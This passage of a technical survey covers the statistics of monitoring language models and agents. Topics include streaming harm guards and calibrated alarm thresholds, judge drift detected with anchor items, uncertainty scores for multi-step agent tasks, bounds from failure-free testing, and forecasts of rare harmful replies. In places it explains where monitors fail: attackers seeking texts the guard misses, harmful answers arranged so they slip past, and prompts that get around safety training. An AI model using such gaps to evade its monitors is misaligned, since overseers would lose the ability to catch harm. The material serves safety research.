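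The averaging also reduced the guard's ability to detect harm that starts late in a text. In an earlier round of training, an equal average caught 47.6% of such cases and had an F1 of 81.0. The new guard without averaging caught 72.6%, but its F1 was 76.3. A developer who picks the guard with the best benchmark score would therefore pick the one that is worse at monitoring a text as it is written.

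Even a good streaming guard lets through the harmful text written before it raises an alarm. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of output for the most dangerous subjects. An agent would have to hold back its actions in the same way, since stopping it afterward doesn't undo them.

### Do the calibration trajectories resemble new ones?

A streaming guard can supply the scores, and a calibrated threshold can turn them into alarms with a known limit on the rate of false ones. The limit holds only if new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones. This condition can fail if users start asking for longer texts, because each safe text then has more chances to dip below the threshold. It can also fail if a new version of the model writes in a style that the verifier scores differently. The limit on false alarms also does not bound the share of harmful texts that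 the monitor misses, and attackers can look for those texts. Lenin and colleagues report that an earlier version of their guard missed harmful answers arranged in certain ways.

Wrong labels in the calibration set can make a monitor's alarm threshold too low. Suppose that five of the 99 trajectories labeled safe are really harmful, and that the verifier correctly gives them the lowest scores. Alarms on four of them count as false alarms and use up the allowance, so the threshold can't be higher than the fifth one's lowest score. The monitor then misses harmful texts that a higher threshold could have caught without a false alarm on any of the 94 safe trajectories.

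### When the judge changes

The threshold also depends on the judge staying the same. Many judges are commercial models that a company can update without notice. If the new version gives slightly lower scores, the false alarm rate rises even though the monitored model hasn't changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a fall in a product's average score means that the product has become worse or that the judge scoring it has become stricter. Li sets aside a fixed collection of items with human scores, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human scores means that the judge has changed.

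An e-process measures this gap. Let g be the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let g₀ be its average at the start. To test whether the judge has become harsher, each new anchor score multiplies the accumulated evidence by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where λ now stands for the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier scores. A second e-process tests for a more lenient judge. With five scoring criteria there are ten such processes, and by the union bound each of them must reach 10/0.05 = 200 for an overall false alarm rate of 5%. If λ is 2 and the judge scores every anchor 0.1 lower than before, each factor is 1.1 and the alarm comes after 56 anchors. Meanwhile the stricter scores also count against the product, so the anchors have to come often enough to raise their alarm first, or soon after.

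Li tested two real changes to the judge. When a different version of Gemini replaced the judge, the method identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge got stricter instructions, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs and, on a second dataset, in all 240. For comparison, Li ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new anchor score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because it did not correct for repeated testing.

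Anchors can reveal only changes that affect the chosen items. If none of the anchors are medical, the developer may not notice when the judge becomes more lenient about medical advice alone. When the anchors reveal a change, the developer still has to recalibrate the monitor with the new judge.

### Most alarms can still be false

As with the filter for unfamiliar prompts, most alarms are false when harm is rare, and unsafe trajectories may be very rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 is unsafe, and that a monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%. In a million trajectories, it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and flags 49,995 safe ones. The share of alarms that are real is

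90 / (90 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

A reviewer has to read more than 500 alarms to find one unsafe trajectory. If the monitor stops the model at every alarm, it interrupts one in 20 harmless conversations.

For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 90 false alarms in a million trajectories, a rate of 0.009%. The formula that gave 59 successful trajectories for a 5% rate gives about 33,000 for this one, and all of them must be correctly labeled and similar to the trajectories the monitor will see in use.

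## Does confidence in one answer extend to a whole task or to millions of uses?

A monitor with a calibrated threshold can interrupt a text that is going wrong, but it doesn't estimate how likely a whole task is to succeed. Someone who asks an agent to rebook a flight would want that estimate before the agent changes anything. The agent may search a database, ask a question and issue a ticket, and each action changes what it sees next. A company that releases a model has a similar problem, because it has to predict how the model will behave over hundreds of millions of uses from a few thousand test prompts.

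### Why step confidences don't combine

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, add up the uncertainty of everything that happens in a task:

U(task) = U(first request) + Σᵢ [ U(actionᵢ | history) + U(observationᵢ | history) ]

An observation is whatever comes back after an action, such as a customer's reply or a search result. Confidence in a single answer covers just one of these terms. Most methods for longer tasks use only the action terms, either averaging them or taking the worst one. According to Oh and colleagues, this ignores what an agent gains by asking or checking.

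Consider an agent that rebooks a flight in three steps. It infers the new date from the customer's message and has an 80% chance of getting it right. It then asks the customer to confirm, which corrects a wrong date 90% of the time and never spoils a right one. Finally it books the flight, with a 95% chance of doing so correctly. If these chances are independent, the task succeeds with a probability of

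(0.8 + 0.2 · 0.9) · 0.95 ≈ 93%

Multiplying the three step confidences gives 68%. If the agent skipped the question, its real chance of success would be 0.8 · 0.95, or 76%, and so would the product. Asking the customer therefore lowers the product but raises the real chance of success to 93%. The average of the step confidences barely changes, rising from 87.5% without the question to 88.3% with it.

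Neither rule depends on the order of the steps. If the agent asks its question only after buying a nonrefundable ticket, the chance of success returns to 76%, but the product and the average stay the same.

Multiplication can fail even if no step can correct another. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the chance that both succeed as

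p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both rates are 90% and ρ is 0.5, the chance is 85.5% instead of 81%. They measured such correlations in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Steps tended to succeed or fail together for both models tested, and beyond the first few steps the product of the success rates was too low. In chains of separate questions, only one of four conditions showed a correlation, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

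### What should a confidence score for a task measure?

Oh and colleagues ask only that uncertainty be lower, on average, in tasks that succeed than in tasks that fail. Lin and colleagues want an estimate of the probability that the task will succeed, calibrated separately at each checkpoint. The difference matters because an agent's entropy can also be high when it has several equally good next steps.

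Even the weaker requirement is hard to meet. Oh and colleagues tested averaged token probabilities, averaged entropy and stated confidence on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, the AUROC for telling successes from failures ranged from 47% to 69%. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end of failed conversations than toward the end of successful ones. Better methods need data on where tasks go wrong, but only four of the 44 agent benchmarks Oh and colleagues reviewed label every turn.

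In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by looking up articles. After each step, it estimated its chance of getting the final answer right. Over these checkpoints, the expected calibration error was 12.5% for the agent's estimates and 8.4% for the running product of its step confidences. Multiplying confidences can make the estimate too low, and overconfidence in individual steps can offset this, so the product's lower error doesn't show that the method is sound. Across the paper's experiments, the agents' own estimates didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps so far.

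Pooling all checkpoints can also hide errors. Suppose an agent always states 70% confidence but succeeds in 80% of the tasks it has just begun and 60% of those still running at step 40. If there are equally many checkpoints of each kind, the pooled error is zero, even though the agent is overconfident in the long-running tasks. Lin and colleagues found that the pooled figure had hidden overconfidence late in tasks.

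A calibrated probability of failure still isn't enough to decide when to stop an agent. For that, Lin and colleagues use the intervention advantage, a quantity from earlier work:

A = E[utility | intervene now] − E[utility | continue]

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being wrong and loses 1 point if it consults a person who can prevent the mistake. If the mistake is opening the wrong file, which is reversible and loses 2 points, the expected advantage of consulting is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the agent should go ahead. If the mistake is sending a confidential email to the wrong address, which is irreversible and loses 100 points, the advantage is 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should consult the person even though the chance of error is the same.

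### Testing three kinds of score on agents

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether scores designed for single answers can predict success on whole tasks. They used five models: GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The 478 tasks came from four datasets in which agents use tools over several turns: part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

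The first family of scores uses the probabilities of the tokens in each action. The second has the agent attempt the task three more times and measures how well the attempts agree, much as semantic confidence does for answers. For the third, the model reads the transcript and judges whether it succeeded. The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each group, averaged over the combinations of model and dataset:

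| Score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| Self-assessment | One reading of the transcript | 69.1% | 88.5% |
| Agreement on the actions taken | Three more attempts | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| Agreement on the final message | Three more attempts, compared by a small model | 60.3% | 83.2% |
| Agreement on the outcome | Three more attempts, compared by a judge | 68.6% | 86.8% |

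The averages overstate how well the groups with many scores perform, particularly token probabilities, because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best score from each group for each combination after seeing the results. In use, a developer has to choose a score in advance.

How well token probabilities predict success on a whole task depends heavily on how the turns are combined. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the probability of each whole action over all turns gave an AUROC of 73%. Using only the first turn gave 23%, so the score tended to rank failures above successes. No rule for combining turns worked everywhere. For GPT-4o-mini, using the least certain turn gave 72% on retail tasks and 24% on telecom tasks with a length-adjusted version of the score. Of 240 AUROC results for token probabilities, 91 were below 50%, but only 21 were clearly below it given the small number of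 tasks.

Self-assessment transferred best to the function-calling tasks, where the probability a model gave to "True" had an AUROC of 75% to 85%. On airline tasks, the AUROC ranged from 23% to 66%.

Agreement between attempts often worked best, but it can also mean that an agent keeps failing in the same way. The judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both attempts succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded. GPT-4o-mini solved just 11% of the telecom tasks, so most of its pairs were two failures, and agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of 34%.

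Bouchard and Chauhan also report how well the number of turns predicts success, with fewer turns counting as a better sign. Averaged over the 15 combinations from τ²-bench, its AUROC is 66%. Agreement on the outcome, which takes three more attempts at every task, scores about two points higher, at 68%. The probability of "True" scores 59%, and the best fixed rule for token probabilities scores 53%. However, the final number of turns is known only after the agent finishes. The other scores in this study also came from finished tasks, so the results don't show whether acting on them would prevent harm.

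### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Some methods try to follow an early doubt to the later steps that depend on it. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, propose one called RUPA, which works in four stages:

1. It gives every event a local uncertainty U. For the agent's own steps this is the entropy of its tokens, and for tool results it reflects signs of trouble such as error messages.
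2. It links each step to earlier events that it seems to depend on, for instance because it repeats an action or follows an error. Each link has a weight w that depends on its type and shrinks by a fifth for every further step back in time.
3. It computes G, the weighted average of the uncertainty scores of the linked events, and m, an average over all earlier events that favors recent ones.
4. It adds the two kinds of uncertainty: R = U + 0.7G + 0.3m. Later steps use R in the same way.

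Imagine a confident third step with U = 0.1. The step before it has a score of 0.2 and an ordinary link with a weight of 0.35. Two steps back there was an error message with a score of 0.9, and its link has a weight of 0.85 · 0.8 = 0.68. Leaving out two smaller adjustments, G is

(0.35 · 0.2 + 0.68 · 0.9) / (0.35 + 0.68) ≈ 0.66

With the method's default settings, m is 0.5, so R is 0.1 + 0.46 + 0.15 = 0.71. The third step now counts as risky even though the model's confidence in it was high.

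Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on three benchmarks with six open models. It had the highest average AUROC for every model, 1 to 5 points above the next best method. For MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA averaged 71.8% and the next best method 69.4%. Replacing the links with random ones lowered RUPA's average to 68.1%, so the links carry some information. RUPA's scores also helped agents choose between possible actions. On tasks in a computer terminal, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 21.3% of the time when it always took the action with the lowest score, compared with 14.1% when it used entropy to choose and 10.5% when it chose at random.

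The main comparison doesn't include self-assessment, repeated attempts or the number of turns. Omitting the number of turns matters because R tends to grow as a task goes on under the printed formulas. If every step has the same local uncertainty u, the first score is u, the second is 2u, and the third is higher. Lin and colleagues warn that many methods of this type depend on length, and that long tasks fail more often anyway. RUPA beats other probability-based methods, but nobody has shown that it beats counting steps.

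Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted SAUP, an older method that weights each step's uncertainty by the situation in which the step occurs, to their data. The best of their versions had an average AUROC of 43% on τ²-bench, below every simpler score in the comparison above. They caution that this isn't a test of the original method, which needs information that their recordings lack.

### How much do clean tests prove?

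A system that handles ten requests per second receives about 315 million a year. To fail only once a year on average, it needs a failure rate of about 3 in a billion, which is too low for ordinary tests to confirm.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. After n tests without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

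p ≤ 3/n

A million tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in a million, which would mean about 945 failures a year. To lower that bound to one failure a year, the developer would need about 945 million tests without a failure, as many requests as the system handles in three years. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the judge has to detect every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of tests.

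Realistic prompts help with the first condition, but they don't make very rare behaviors easier to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulations, which estimate how common a behavior is under realistic prompts, become too coarse for such events. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling, using an altered model in which harmful replies are common. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

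### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this by a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. They convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that the points for the highest scores should lie close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger numbers of prompts.

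On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Say that it is 10 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 5 for the riskiest in 1,000. The forecast then halves it at each further step:

| Riskiest prompt among | −ln p | Chance of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and sampled one reply to each would probably have seen nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, 100,000 prompts are likely to include one that fails more than a quarter of the time.

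Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances on two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases overall, and in 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

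Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

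### What the forecast takes for granted

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt to the model or new uses that appear after release. Their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, but extrapolating from a thousand prompts to a billion is a factor of a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum add that the forecast can fail even if the distribution doesn't change. The line has to stay straight as far as the forecast extends, and the test has to include the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be the riskiest. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none of them, so the line will describe only the other prompts. Ten billion uses will include about 100 of the dangerous prompts.

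The forecast was tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecast fits it. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalize the model for the forecast's error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The highest chance of a leak also fell. A gentler version of the training, which barely altered the model, reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The training works only if the large set contains the rare kinds of prompt, and they tested only kinds that the model had trained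 on.

### An average can hide a bad day

Failures of a deployed model often share a cause. The same network answers every user, so an update that weakens its refusals affects all users at once. A broken search tool can mislead thousands of agents in the same hour, and a prompt that gets around the safety training can spread online within a day. Lin and colleagues note that agents with similar training can make the same mistakes, so having a second agent check the first may not help much.

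Suppose two systems each handle 864,000 requests a day and fail on an average of one request in a million. If failures in the first system are independent, it has 0.86 failures a day on average, and more than five on only about one day in 3,600. The second system fails only when a certain fault is present, which happens on one day in 1,000, and on that day it fails on one request in 1,000. It has about 864 failures that day and none on the other 999. A hospital or a bank might cope with one failure a day but not with hundreds in a single day.

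A small correlation is enough to produce this difference. If any two requests on the same day have a correlation of ρ, then for m requests a day the variance of the daily number of failures is

m · p(1 − p) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the second system ρ is only 0.001, but the last factor is about 864.

Clustering also weakens the 3/n bound, because n has to count independent tests. If a million prompts all pass on one ordinary day, the developer has still observed only one day. To be 95% sure that bad days are rarer than one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years, no matter how many prompts are tested each day. Causing suspected faults on purpose, for instance by feeding the agents wrong search results, is faster but covers only the faults that someone has thought of.
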